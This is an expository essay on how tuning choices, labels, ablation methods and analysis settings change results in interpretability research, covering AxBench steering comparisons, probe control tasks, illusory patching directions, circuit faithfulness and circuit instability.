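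Machine-learning researchers have found that apparent progress can come from unequal tuning. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) tuned several recurrent networks with the same automatic search. The standard LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat newer designs whose published results had been better. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) made a similar comparison of methods that learn to measure how alike two images are. They report that papers had often claimed newer methods doubled the accuracy of old ones, but that the newer methods were at best slightly better under equal conditions.

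### What AxBench compared

Interpretability researchers have had a similar dispute over whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are useful for steering. It began with *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests methods at two fixed layers in each of two models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. Each of the four combinations of model and layer has 500 concepts, taken from automatically written labels of SAE features, such as "phrases indicating time indicators or duration". A steered model has to include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions.

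Wu and colleagues used ten instructions and 14 steering strengths for each concept. They chose the strength using five of the instructions and tested it on the other five. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction, and fluency. The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

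The public ranking in Stanford NLP's *AxBench* code repository includes these scores:

| Method | Average | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
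| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, learns a direction from labelled examples. Difference in means produced the antonym vector v. The SAE row uses the feature that supplied the concept's label, while SAE-A uses labelled examples to find the feature that best detects the concept. SAE-A did slightly worse on average, an early sign that a feature can be good at detecting a concept but bad at producing it.

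The methods were not tuned equally. Prompting had no strength to tune, but GPT-4o-mini wrote a prompt for each concept. For the trained methods, Wu and colleagues also searched over training settings, using ten concepts that also appear in the test. Ten concepts out of 500 can't have raised the average much directly, but a ready-made SAE and a difference in means got no comparable search because they have no training settings.

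Unequal tuning can't explain why prompting won, since prompting had the smallest search. The result doesn't show how well the other methods could do with a larger search. Prompting also used GPT-4o-mini, which gave it an advantage over methods that used only the model's own activations.

The fixed layers nominally treat the methods equally, but they affect the size of the gaps. Difference in means beats SAEs by 0.120 at layer 10 of the smaller model and by 0.027 at layer 20. In the larger model, it leads by 0.131 at layer 20 and by 0.018 at layer 31. It is ahead in all four tasks, so the ranking looks reliable, but its lead can be large or negligible depending on the layer, and the layers were not chosen to benefit either method.

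### Whether AxBench tuned each concept separately

Later papers disagree about how the benchmark chose its strengths. Wu and colleagues write that they chose a separate strength for each concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write that the selected value "is used across all features", and present their own use of a separate strength for each feature as a departure from the benchmark.

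The evidence supports the original paper's account, in which the SAE score of 0.165 already reflects a strength chosen separately for each concept. If Jørgensen and Hansen were right that the score came from a single shared setting, that setting could explain some of the features' weakness. The procedure in the documentation of Stanford NLP's code, which is to select the best strength on the evaluation set and then run the test set, fits both descriptions. But Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, also describe the selection as separate for each concept, and *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* selects a strength for each vector when it runs the benchmark.

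One of Jørgensen and Hansen's own results fits this conclusion. They steered with 100 random SAE features in their setup, keeping the existing labels, and got scores largely consistent with the benchmark's. If a shared strength had been lowering the features' scores, using separate strengths should have raised them.

However, five instructions are few for choosing between 14 strengths. Jin and colleagues measured how much scores for the same concept vary between instructions. The standard deviation was about 0.43 for their own steering method, so an average over five instructions has a standard error of about 0.19. With that much noise, a search will often miss the best strength. Missing it matters little if a method works over a broad range of strengths, but more if the range is as narrow as it was for the Eiffel Tower feature, so five instructions can be enough to tune one method and too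 few for another.

### Filtering the features

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that SAEs did badly because the benchmark used the wrong features. Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it, but the feature may not make the model write that text. For example, a feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B responded to the word "primary". At medium strengths it had no visible effect on the concept, and at high strengths it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". By contrast, a feature for "hair" in layer 22 produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

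To tell such features apart, Arad and colleagues first use the logit lens, which converts the feature's direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary, and keep the top 20 tokens. They then give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. Let p be the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens now ranks highest, r its rank, and V the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in

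(1 − r/V) × p

caused by amplifying the feature. Computing it takes about six seconds per feature and needs no labelled examples of the concept.

Arad and colleagues steered Gemma 2 9B with the benchmark's features, first using all of them and then only those with an output score of at least 0.1. They took the other methods' scores from the original paper.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
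| SAE, original benchmark | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, new run, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, new run, filtered features | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, original benchmark | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, original benchmark | 0.602 | 0.580 |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) changes the model's behaviour by training a small set of extra weights. From the first row to the third, the SAE score rises by a factor of 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. Part of this rise comes from the new run, before any filtering. The filter raises the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 but only 1.2 at layer 31, where the new run accounts for three quarters of the gain.

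Arad and colleagues' run differed from the benchmark's in its instructions, its judge (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), and the order in which the ratings were averaged. The benchmark computes the harmonic mean of the ratings for each answer and then averages the results, whereas Arad and colleagues first averaged each rating over the five test answers and then took the harmonic mean of those averages.

For the same ratings, averaging across answers before taking the harmonic mean can give a higher score than the benchmark's order, and never a lower one. Suppose one answer follows the instruction but ignores the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2, and another includes the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2. The benchmark scores each answer zero, so their average is zero. Averaging the ratings first gives 1, 1 and 2, whose harmonic mean is 1.2, although neither answer did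 what the user wanted.

The filtered SAEs beat ReFT-r1 by 0.069 at layer 31, but ReFT-r1's score comes from the old run. The change of run alone raised the unfiltered SAEs' score by 0.247, so it is unknown whether the filtered SAEs would still be ahead if ReFT-r1 were also scored with the new judge and averaging.

### Which concepts the filter leaves

Filtering also changed the set of concepts. When a feature fails the filter, its concept drops out of the SAE average, because Arad and colleagues don't look for a replacement feature. The copied scores for the other methods still cover all 500 concepts.

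The paper doesn't report how many concepts remained, but its averages set a limit. Let c be the share that passed the filter. The removed concepts can't have scored below zero, so at layer 20

c × 0.546 ≤ 0.293

and c is at most 54%. At layer 31, the same calculation gives at most 82%. At least 230 of the 500 concepts at layer 20 are therefore missing from the filtered average.

If those concepts were hard for every method, removing them only on one side can reverse a ranking. Take 40 easy concepts and 60 hard ones, with these invented scores:

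| Method | Easy concepts | Hard concepts | All concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

Difference in means is better than SAEs on both groups. But if the filter keeps only the easy concepts for SAEs, they score 0.60 against 0.46 for difference in means and appear better. To avoid this, the researcher would have to score every method on the concepts that passed the filter.

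In a separate experiment, Arad and colleagues compared their filter with removing the same number of features at random, and random removal didn't improve steering. This shows that the output score identifies features that steer better, but it doesn't show that the corresponding concepts are equally hard for other methods.

Leaving out the failures doesn't help someone who needs all 500 concepts. Counting each missing concept as zero would put the filtered SAEs at or below the unfiltered score of 0.293 at layer 20. The filter is still useful because it identifies in advance which features probably won't steer well, so the user can switch to prompting for those concepts. A fair report would give the share of concepts the method covers alongside its score on them.

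The repository's ranking lists the filtered SAEs at 0.508, between ReFT-r1 at 0.543 and difference in means at 0.239, without adjusting for the missing concepts. The filtered score is an average over the two tasks on the larger model, while most other scores are averages over all four tasks. On those two tasks alone, ReFT-r1 averages 0.516, which reduces its lead over the filtered SAEs from 0.035 to 0.008. The listed scores for ReFT-r1 and the filtered SAEs are still hard to compare because they are based on different concepts, judges and averaging.

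### New labels from tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well as the features. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each SAE feature and tag, they checked how well the feature's activity predicted the tag. A feature predicted the tag for a post if it was active on more than a certain share of the post's tokens, and they tried 19 thresholds from 5% to 95%.

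They measured the match with a version of the F1 score, which is high only if the feature responds to most posts with the tag and few without it. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then kept the 50 best matches. For each of these, they tried 20 strengths on 20 instructions. In every round of cross-validation, they chose the strength using 15 instructions and tested it on the other five, so they used three times as many instructions to choose it as the benchmark does.

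The researchers also tuned several settings of the labelling procedure, mostly by hand, using seven forums and layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. They held out the other four forums and layer 17. Features steered well in both layers, so the result doesn't depend only on the data used for tuning.

On several forums, the SAE features scored about as well as LoRA had in the original benchmark, but worse than prompting. They nearly matched prompting on the rating for including the concept, so most of the remaining gap came from answers that were less fluent or followed the instruction less well.

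LoRA's score again came from the original concepts. Prompting also improved when Jørgensen and Hansen switched to the new labels, perhaps because a model understands "baseball" better than a long automatic description. This is direct evidence that the new concepts were easier, so LoRA might have improved too if they had trained it on them. Their results show that SAE features can reach LoRA's old score, but not that the two methods perform equally well on the same concepts.

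Easier labels explain only part of the gain. When the researchers gave the features their procedure had selected their original labels back, those features still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. Removing that filter made only a modest difference, so matching features to tags had already found many that influence what the model writes.

The two replies needed very different amounts of labelled data:

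| Method | Labelled data for choosing or building the direction |
|---|---|
| SAE in the original benchmark | None beyond the feature's automatic label |
| Difference in means in the original benchmark | 72 examples with the concept and 72 without |
| Filtered SAE | None beyond the feature's automatic label |
| SAE with Stack Exchange labels | At least 50 tagged posts per concept, plus the forum's other posts |

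All four also needed instructions for choosing the strength. But the last method requires labelled examples of a concept, and one of the main attractions of SAEs is that researchers can steer towards a concept without collecting any. A researcher who has 50 posts about baseball and thousands about other things can also compute a difference-in-means vector from them. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't test that vector, so their experiment can't show whether using the SAE is better than using the labelled posts alone.

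Keeping only the 50 best matches also makes the choice of test concepts depend partly on the SAE. If no feature matches "chess openings", that tag never counts as a failure. Someone who starts with a list of concepts would want to know how many have a usable feature. The method also may not work on other models, since the researchers failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with a different set of SAEs.

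### SAE directions and SAE pipelines

Some of the findings are about the SAEs themselves. Their dictionaries contain many directions, at several layers, that make Gemma 2 9B write reasonably fluent text about a recognisable concept. Golden Gate Claude had already shown that one well-chosen feature could steer a model this way. The low benchmark average is consistent with that demonstration, because an average over 500 concepts can be low even if some features work very well.

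The results also show that a feature's usual label is a poor guide to its effect. For example, if a feature is labeled as responding to time expressions, researchers can't assume that amplifying it will make the model write about time. This matters to anyone who uses the labels to explain what a model is doing.

The rankings, by contrast, compare whole pipelines, which differ in how they choose concepts, features, strengths and scores. The average of 0.165 comes from a pipeline that selects a feature by its automatic label, at a fixed layer, and picks from 14 strengths. The score of 0.546 comes from one that does not have to steer towards every concept. Neither number measures how well SAEs work in general, or shows how an SAE compares with a difference in means when both have the same concepts and data.

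That comparison would be simple to run. The researcher would fix a list of concepts in advance and give both methods the same labelled examples. The SAE method would use them to choose a feature, and the other method would average them. Both would search over strengths on the same scale relative to the activations, with the same instructions, judge and order of averaging. The average would include concepts without a suitable feature. Prompting would probably still do best, since it beat SAEs in all three papers, and Jørgensen and Hansen note that developers train these models to follow prompts.

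### A baseline at one layer and at every layer

Researchers who propose a new method also have to decide how to set up the baselines. They usually spend months on the new method, but may run a baseline only once, with a setting taken from another paper. Copying a baseline's published score avoids even that run, but the score reflects the concepts, judge and search over settings used in the earlier paper.

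Jin and colleagues show how much such a decision can matter. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network that moves the activation in several steps towards a concept described in words. One of their baselines, AcT (activation transport), stretches and shifts each entry of the activation so that activations from text without the concept resemble those from text with it. They ran AcT once at layer 20 only and once at every layer. For both versions, they used the same 144 examples per concept and chose from 11 strengths using five instructions.

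| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, layer 20 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| SAE, layer 20 | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| AcT, layer 20 | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| AcT, all layers | 0.187 | 0.161 |

Steering at every layer raised AcT's score by 30% on the 2B model and lowered it by 40% on the 9B model. With steering at layer 20, AcT was slightly worse than SAEs on the 2B model and clearly better on the 9B model. Steering at every layer reversed both results. A researcher could therefore make AcT look better or worse than SAEs on either model by choosing which layers to steer, without changing the number of settings tried.

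One possible reason is that the same strength has a different effect in the two versions. Changes made at every layer can build up, and the 9B model has 42 layers while the 2B model has 26, so even the lowest strength tested, 0.2, may have been too high for the larger model. In that case, the 11 strengths were enough for one layer but covered the wrong range for 42. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, but a search over lower strengths would.

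Jin and colleagues report both versions, which lets readers see the problem. They could instead treat "one layer or all layers" as another hyperparameter and choose it on validation data. If the validation data picked the better version for each model, AcT would get close to 0.187 and 0.270. This doubles AcT's search, so the other methods should get a similar extension, such as a second layer.

None of these choices casts doubt on the main result on the smaller model, where FLAS scored 1.015 on concepts absent from its training and prompting scored 0.762. FLAS also searched over fewer settings at test time than the baselines, because it used one fixed strength for all concepts. But it was trained much more, on about 16,000 concepts, while AcT was fitted to each concept separately using 144 examples.

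Jin and colleagues found another case in which the ranking of two methods reverses as the budget grows. FLAS did worse than prompting on new concepts when trained on up to about 1,900 concepts, but better when trained on about 5,500. Prompting is therefore likely to work better for someone with data for only a few hundred concepts.

The lead over prompting is much smaller on the 9B model, 1.113 to 1.091. The prompting score comes from an earlier paper that used a different sample of concepts, because the benchmark's list of held-out concepts isn't public. On the smaller model, the standard error over 100 concepts was about 0.024. If it is similar on the 9B model, the lead of 0.022 could easily come from the choice of concepts.

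## Whether a claimed mechanism survives other reasonable settings

A method can perform best in a fair comparison without showing how the model works. If the antonym vector v steers better than an SAE feature after an equal search, v is the better tool, but the model may still not use v when it processes antonym pairs.

A good score at one setting can't establish the claimed mechanism, because the vector might act through a route that the model doesn't normally use, or carry general information about the prompt along with the task. Searching over settings can also recover the effect in a way that weakens the claim. In Mistral, for example, naming capitals required a vector built from 128 heads.

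Several kinds of evidence can agree and still mislead. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) studied attention heads in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. On clock-time problems, removing five heads from Qwen 2.5 7B lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on other kinds of problems. Probes could read task information from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's own activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from removing it.

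When Quirke copied this head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209. It rose by 1.338 when the activation came from another subtraction prompt, so the head was carrying something broader than a signal to add. Quirke ran the full test on roughly 8 of 15 combinations of model and problem type and found no clean transfer in any of them. The test did detect known function vectors in simpler prompts, but that doesn't prove it would detect every kind of transferable state.

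### Probes that learn random labels

A flexible method can also supply the structure that a researcher hopes to find in the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019) showed this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes that predict a word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, so "cat" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can only predict them by recognising each word and memorising its label.

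They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Someone tuning for accuracy would choose the large MLP, which gains 0.1 points on the real labels and is by far the best at memorising random ones. Because it can memorise random labels so well, its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about what ELMo represents, though this doesn't prove that it memorised the real labels too.

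The choice of measure can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2% and 96.6%, but selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 compared with 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't much resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same label. The best strategy is therefore to memorise each word's label and guess for unfamiliar words. So a probe could do badly on the control for reasons that have little to do with how it handles real grammar.

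Researchers can answer part of this objection with a control that tests for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the success labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

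### Directions that a search can create

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a search can find a direction that controls the model's output even though the model doesn't normally use it. So a steering or patching experiment isn't necessarily safer than a probe just because it changes the output.

They studied subspace patching, which replaces only the part of an activation that lies along one direction. If u is a direction of length 1, and h_A and h_B are activations from two prompts, patching from A into B gives

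h_B ← h_B + (u·h_A − u·h_B)u

Their simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃. The output always equals x. Here h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output, and h₂ could change the output but is always zero. Only h₃ carries the input to the output.

Suppose the input is 1, and the researcher patches in the activation for an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, although the network normally uses neither h₁ nor h₂ to compute its answer. The patch takes the difference in h₁ between the two inputs and uses it to move h₂ away from zero. Makelov and colleagues call h₂ a dormant pathway.

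They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on a task called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt mentions Mary and John, then ends with "John gave a bottle of milk to", and the model should continue with "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a gradient descent method, to look for a direction that encodes which name comes first. They searched in the MLP at layer 8, which earlier work had found contributes little to the task, and in the residual stream after that layer.

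The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average, which was the goal of the patch.

| Patch | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

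The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. For the residual stream direction, it is the part that three important later heads don't read. Removing the disconnected part destroyed most of the MLP direction's effect but little of the residual stream direction's. Patching the whole MLP activation even made the model slightly more confident in the right name.

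Held-out data couldn't have exposed this problem, because Makelov and colleagues already tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence templates. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with an even larger effect, so the search's success doesn't depend on anything the MLP learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the same test to h₃, the value that actually carries the input in the small network. Patching h₃ from 1 to 5 gave an output of 5. After they removed the part of the h₃ direction that the output weights cancel, the patch gave only 1.8, so the test classifies this faithful direction as an illusion too.

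This is a sound objection to using the test alone. Makelov and colleagues had already conceded that the labels in their small network are somewhat artificial, because rotating the hidden layer makes the illusory direction play the role of the faithful one. Their argument about GPT-2 also relies on the whole-MLP patch and the random weights, which the h₃ example doesn't explain.

The two groups also interpret the size of the effect differently. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which Wu and colleagues regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to the same task, so one can matter without changing the answer on its own. For a prompt with the average logit difference of 3.5, a 46.7% reduction lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33:1 to about 6.5:1, which is a real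 effect but usually too small to change the answer.

Wu and colleagues also criticise a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction may only have learned to return one particular answer. But both groups found that DAS works well in the residual stream after layer 8, where it changed the answer in 70% to 75% of cases. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there, because everything earlier layers contribute at a token position has to pass through it. They also recommend checking the result with tests other than the one the search optimised.

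### One circuit, several faithfulness scores

Results can depend on the setting even when nobody searches for the best one. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues published a circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2 small, which became the most studied circuit in a language model. To test it, they replaced the activations outside the circuit with averages and measured its faithfulness:

faithfulness = logit difference with only the circuit intact / logit difference of the full model

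The circuit scored 87% on the original test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept the circuit the same and changed the test. The score rose when they ablated individual connections instead of whole components. It tended to fall when they replaced activations with those from another prompt instead of averages, or when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations of these settings gave scores above 100% or below 0%.

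A circuit's faithfulness score can depend even on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives a faithfulness of 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Neither average shows that the circuit differs from the model on both prompts. Miller and colleagues found wide variation of this kind in the IOI circuit, which was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts.

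They don't conclude that one ablation method is right. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to pick the right name. Replacing them with zeros removes that information too, so the circuit must also include whatever makes the model produce a name at all.

Miller and colleagues showed that whether a connection belongs to a circuit can depend on the ablation method. They used tiny transformers whose algorithms they knew because the models had been compiled rather than trained. In one, a connection carries information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing its activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but replacing it with zeros breaks the model, so the connection belongs to the circuit only under the second method. When they used the same kind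 of ablation to define the correct circuit and to search for it, all three discovery algorithms they tested recovered it perfectly.

When a result changes with the ablation method, the researcher has to check whether both methods test the same claim. If they do, the change is evidence against the claim. If one method also tests what causes the model to output a name, the researcher may only need to state the claim more precisely.

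### How much circuits vary

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measures how much the discovered circuit itself changes. It treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts, so the circuit will vary from sample to sample.

Some of this variation comes from the model. In GPT-2 small, the exactly computed effect of each connection had a standard deviation across prompts that was often about half the average effect. Edge attribution patching, the faster gradient method, often gave standard deviations larger than the average. A discovery algorithm then keeps or discards each connection, so a small change in a score near the cutoff can change the circuit.

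They ran circuit discovery on 100 versions of each dataset, made by sampling its prompts with replacement. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The table gives averages over three models and three tasks. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

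| Change to the data | Jaccard index | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Changing the method could have a larger effect. In Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, the circuits from seven configurations were compared with the most typical circuit for each task. On a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, one configuration's circuit and the typical circuit shared 3 of their 35 combined connections (a Jaccard index of 0.086). On IOI, the lowest index was 0.071, or 1 connection out of 14. Circuits for subject-verb agreement were more stable, with indices of at least 0.53.

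The differences between the IOI circuits are weak evidence that a good circuit would be unstable, because these circuits explained the model poorly. They had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. The year task is a better test because most of its circuits had an error of about 20%.

Méloux and colleagues distinguish this instability from non-identifiability, in which several circuits fit equally well even with unlimited data. More prompts or better approximations could reduce instability but can't remove non-identifiability. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average Jaccard index over at least 100 resampled datasets exceeds 0.8.

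### Multiverse analysis and the flip rate

Changing one choice at a time can miss problems that appear only in combination. Psychologists had a similar problem, because a researcher who can choose how to process the data can often find a version that gives a significant result. In 2016, Steegen and colleagues proposed multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every defensible version of an analysis and report all the results. Simonsohn and colleagues later introduced the specification curve, a plot that sorts the results and shows which choices produced each one.

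*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) applied this approach to circuit discovery, motivated by the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how their systems work. If a provider submits a circuit as evidence, another competent analyst using the same tool should reach a compatible conclusion.

Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run, then searched for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under every combination of seven choices. Each combination is called a specification, and every option came from a published implementation. Fixed code turned each circuit into one of nine possible claims, which state whether its components lie mainly in early, middle or late layers and whether it is sparse, moderate or distributed.

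The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, picked at random, give different claims. If N specifications produce a claim and n_c of them give claim c, then

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

Suppose ten specifications give three claims about the antonym task. Five place it in early layers, three in late layers and two in middle layers. Then

F = 1 − (5×4 + 3×2 + 2×1) / (10×9) = 1 − 28/90 ≈ 0.69

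Comparing the ten specifications in pairs leads to the same conclusion, since 31 of the 45 pairs disagree. A researcher who ran only one specification could report "early layers" without knowing that half of the ten give a different answer.

The flip rate F depends on how finely the researcher divides the claims. If middle and late layers counted as one claim, the split would be 5/5 and F would fall to 0.56. With nine equally common claims and thousands of specifications, F would be about 0.89.

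### Mahale's 15,840 specifications

One of the seven discovery methods crashed on every attempt, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 7,561 produced a claim, and the rest produced no circuit that met the size rule.

When two specifications each produced a claim, the claims disagreed 73.2% of the time. Of the specifications that produced a claim, 41.1% gave the most common one, a distributed circuit in early layers, and 28.5% gave the second most common, a sparse circuit in late layers. These two claims contradict each other about where the model does the task. Even Mahale's loosest standard for submitting evidence required 80% of specifications to give the same claim.

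The next table shows the flip rate when Mahale compared only specifications with the same option for one choice.

| Choice held the same | Options planned | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation metric | 4 | 59.4% |
| Ablation method | 7 | 70.1% |
| Discovery method | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for circuit size | 3 | 70.7% |
| Type of corrupted prompt | 4 | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random seed | 5 | 73.1% |

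Using the same metric reduces disagreement between specifications the most, but specifications that share a metric still usually disagree. Using the same ablation method and corrupted prompt would help less, even though the combination of the two explained 78.8% of the variation in circuit size and the metric explained only 0.7%.

Circuit size strongly affects the claims. When Mahale dropped the size class and compared only the location, the flip rate was 57.3%. When the two circuits also had the same number of connections, it fell to 27.1%. The 27.1% figure is the fairest for a claim about where the model does the task, because neither the size class nor a difference in size can cause a disagreement.

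But the 27.1% is an average of very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections always led to the same claim, probably because they include almost every component. Smaller circuits led to different claims in 34% to 58% of pairs when the claim included the size class. Circuits with 10 connections make up just over half of the same-size pairs, and circuits with 10,000 make up more than a third, so a different mix of sizes could raise or lower the average substantially.

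Discovered circuits still contain information. At equal size, claims about them flipped 27.5% of the time with the size class included, compared with 42.3% for random circuits. Without matching for size, the discovered circuits looked less stable than random ones, but Mahale attributes this to differences in size. The median pair of discovered circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.04, which is low but well above the roughly 0.003 expected by chance for circuits of 200 connections.

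The discarded specifications are a serious limitation because they make up 52.3% of the total and are spread unevenly across metrics. The comprehensiveness metric lost 0.3% of its specifications, while the sufficiency metric lost 77.9%. Comprehensiveness therefore accounted for 52% of the claims instead of the planned 25%. A different rule for choosing circuit size could have changed both the mix of metrics and the flip rate.

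The study also covers only one task in one small model from 2019. Mahale planned a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared. The software covers only some published methods, so a multiverse that included more of them might show more disagreement.

Excluding comparisons between different questions could also reduce the disagreement. Miller and colleagues showed that zero ablation and mean ablation can require different circuits because they test different versions of the task. Mahale counts such differences as disagreements, which makes sense for an auditor who reads only that "the model does this in early layers". But a researcher studying how the model chooses between two names would be right to exclude ablation methods that also test why it produces a name. Holding the ablation method constant lowers Mahale's flip rate only to 70.1%, so the choice of method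 explains little of the overall instability.

### Whether different circuits can be equivalent

Different circuits might also be interchangeable descriptions of one mechanism. If a model has several redundant connections, one run of a discovery algorithm may keep one of them and the next run may keep another, producing different circuits that do the same thing.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this on a copying task. The model sees a sequence such as "A B C D", then some unrelated words, then "A B C", and should continue with "D". The researchers filled the sequences with words from four frequency bands and added a mixed control. They ran the ACDC algorithm three times for each of these five conditions on five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. They chose one pruning threshold per model on the mixed control and used it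 for every band, so separate tuning can't explain differences between bands.

Even two runs on the same band gave different circuits, with average Jaccard indices from 0.79 in the smallest model to 0.39 in the largest. But connections that appeared only in one band's circuits kept 81% to 97% of their benefit on the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

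The researchers also checked that their method could detect a real difference. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, confirmed that the models used different components for each rule, and found that the circuits differed in function as well as structure.

Their conclusion also held at other thresholds. Moving to the next higher or lower threshold changed circuit size by a factor of two or three, but changed the share of the benefit that carried over by at most 5.5 percentage points. The claim that the bands share a mechanism therefore passed this check, though a claim about particular connections would have failed it.

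The circuits weren't perfectly interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words reached 92.1% accuracy on more common words, but circuits from more common words reached only 71.7% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the gap to the circuits from more common words being smaller.

Mahale tested whether equivalence could explain the flip rate by checking whether pairs of circuits got the same IOI examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples. Two circuits will agree on many examples by chance, so Mahale also computed Cohen's kappa:

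κ = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015, which implies that chance agreement was about 59.7%. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

That holds for the whole collection, but the good circuits could still be equivalent to each other. Accuracy rose from 51% to 95% with circuit size, and circuits that are right only half the time can't be equivalent descriptions of how the model does the task, because they don't do it well. A low kappa is less informative for accurate circuits. If two circuits are each right on 95% of examples and make independent errors, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of examples, yet kappa is zero. The circuits in the copying study met a stricter requirement, since nearly all of them kept at least 80% of the full model's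 accuracy.

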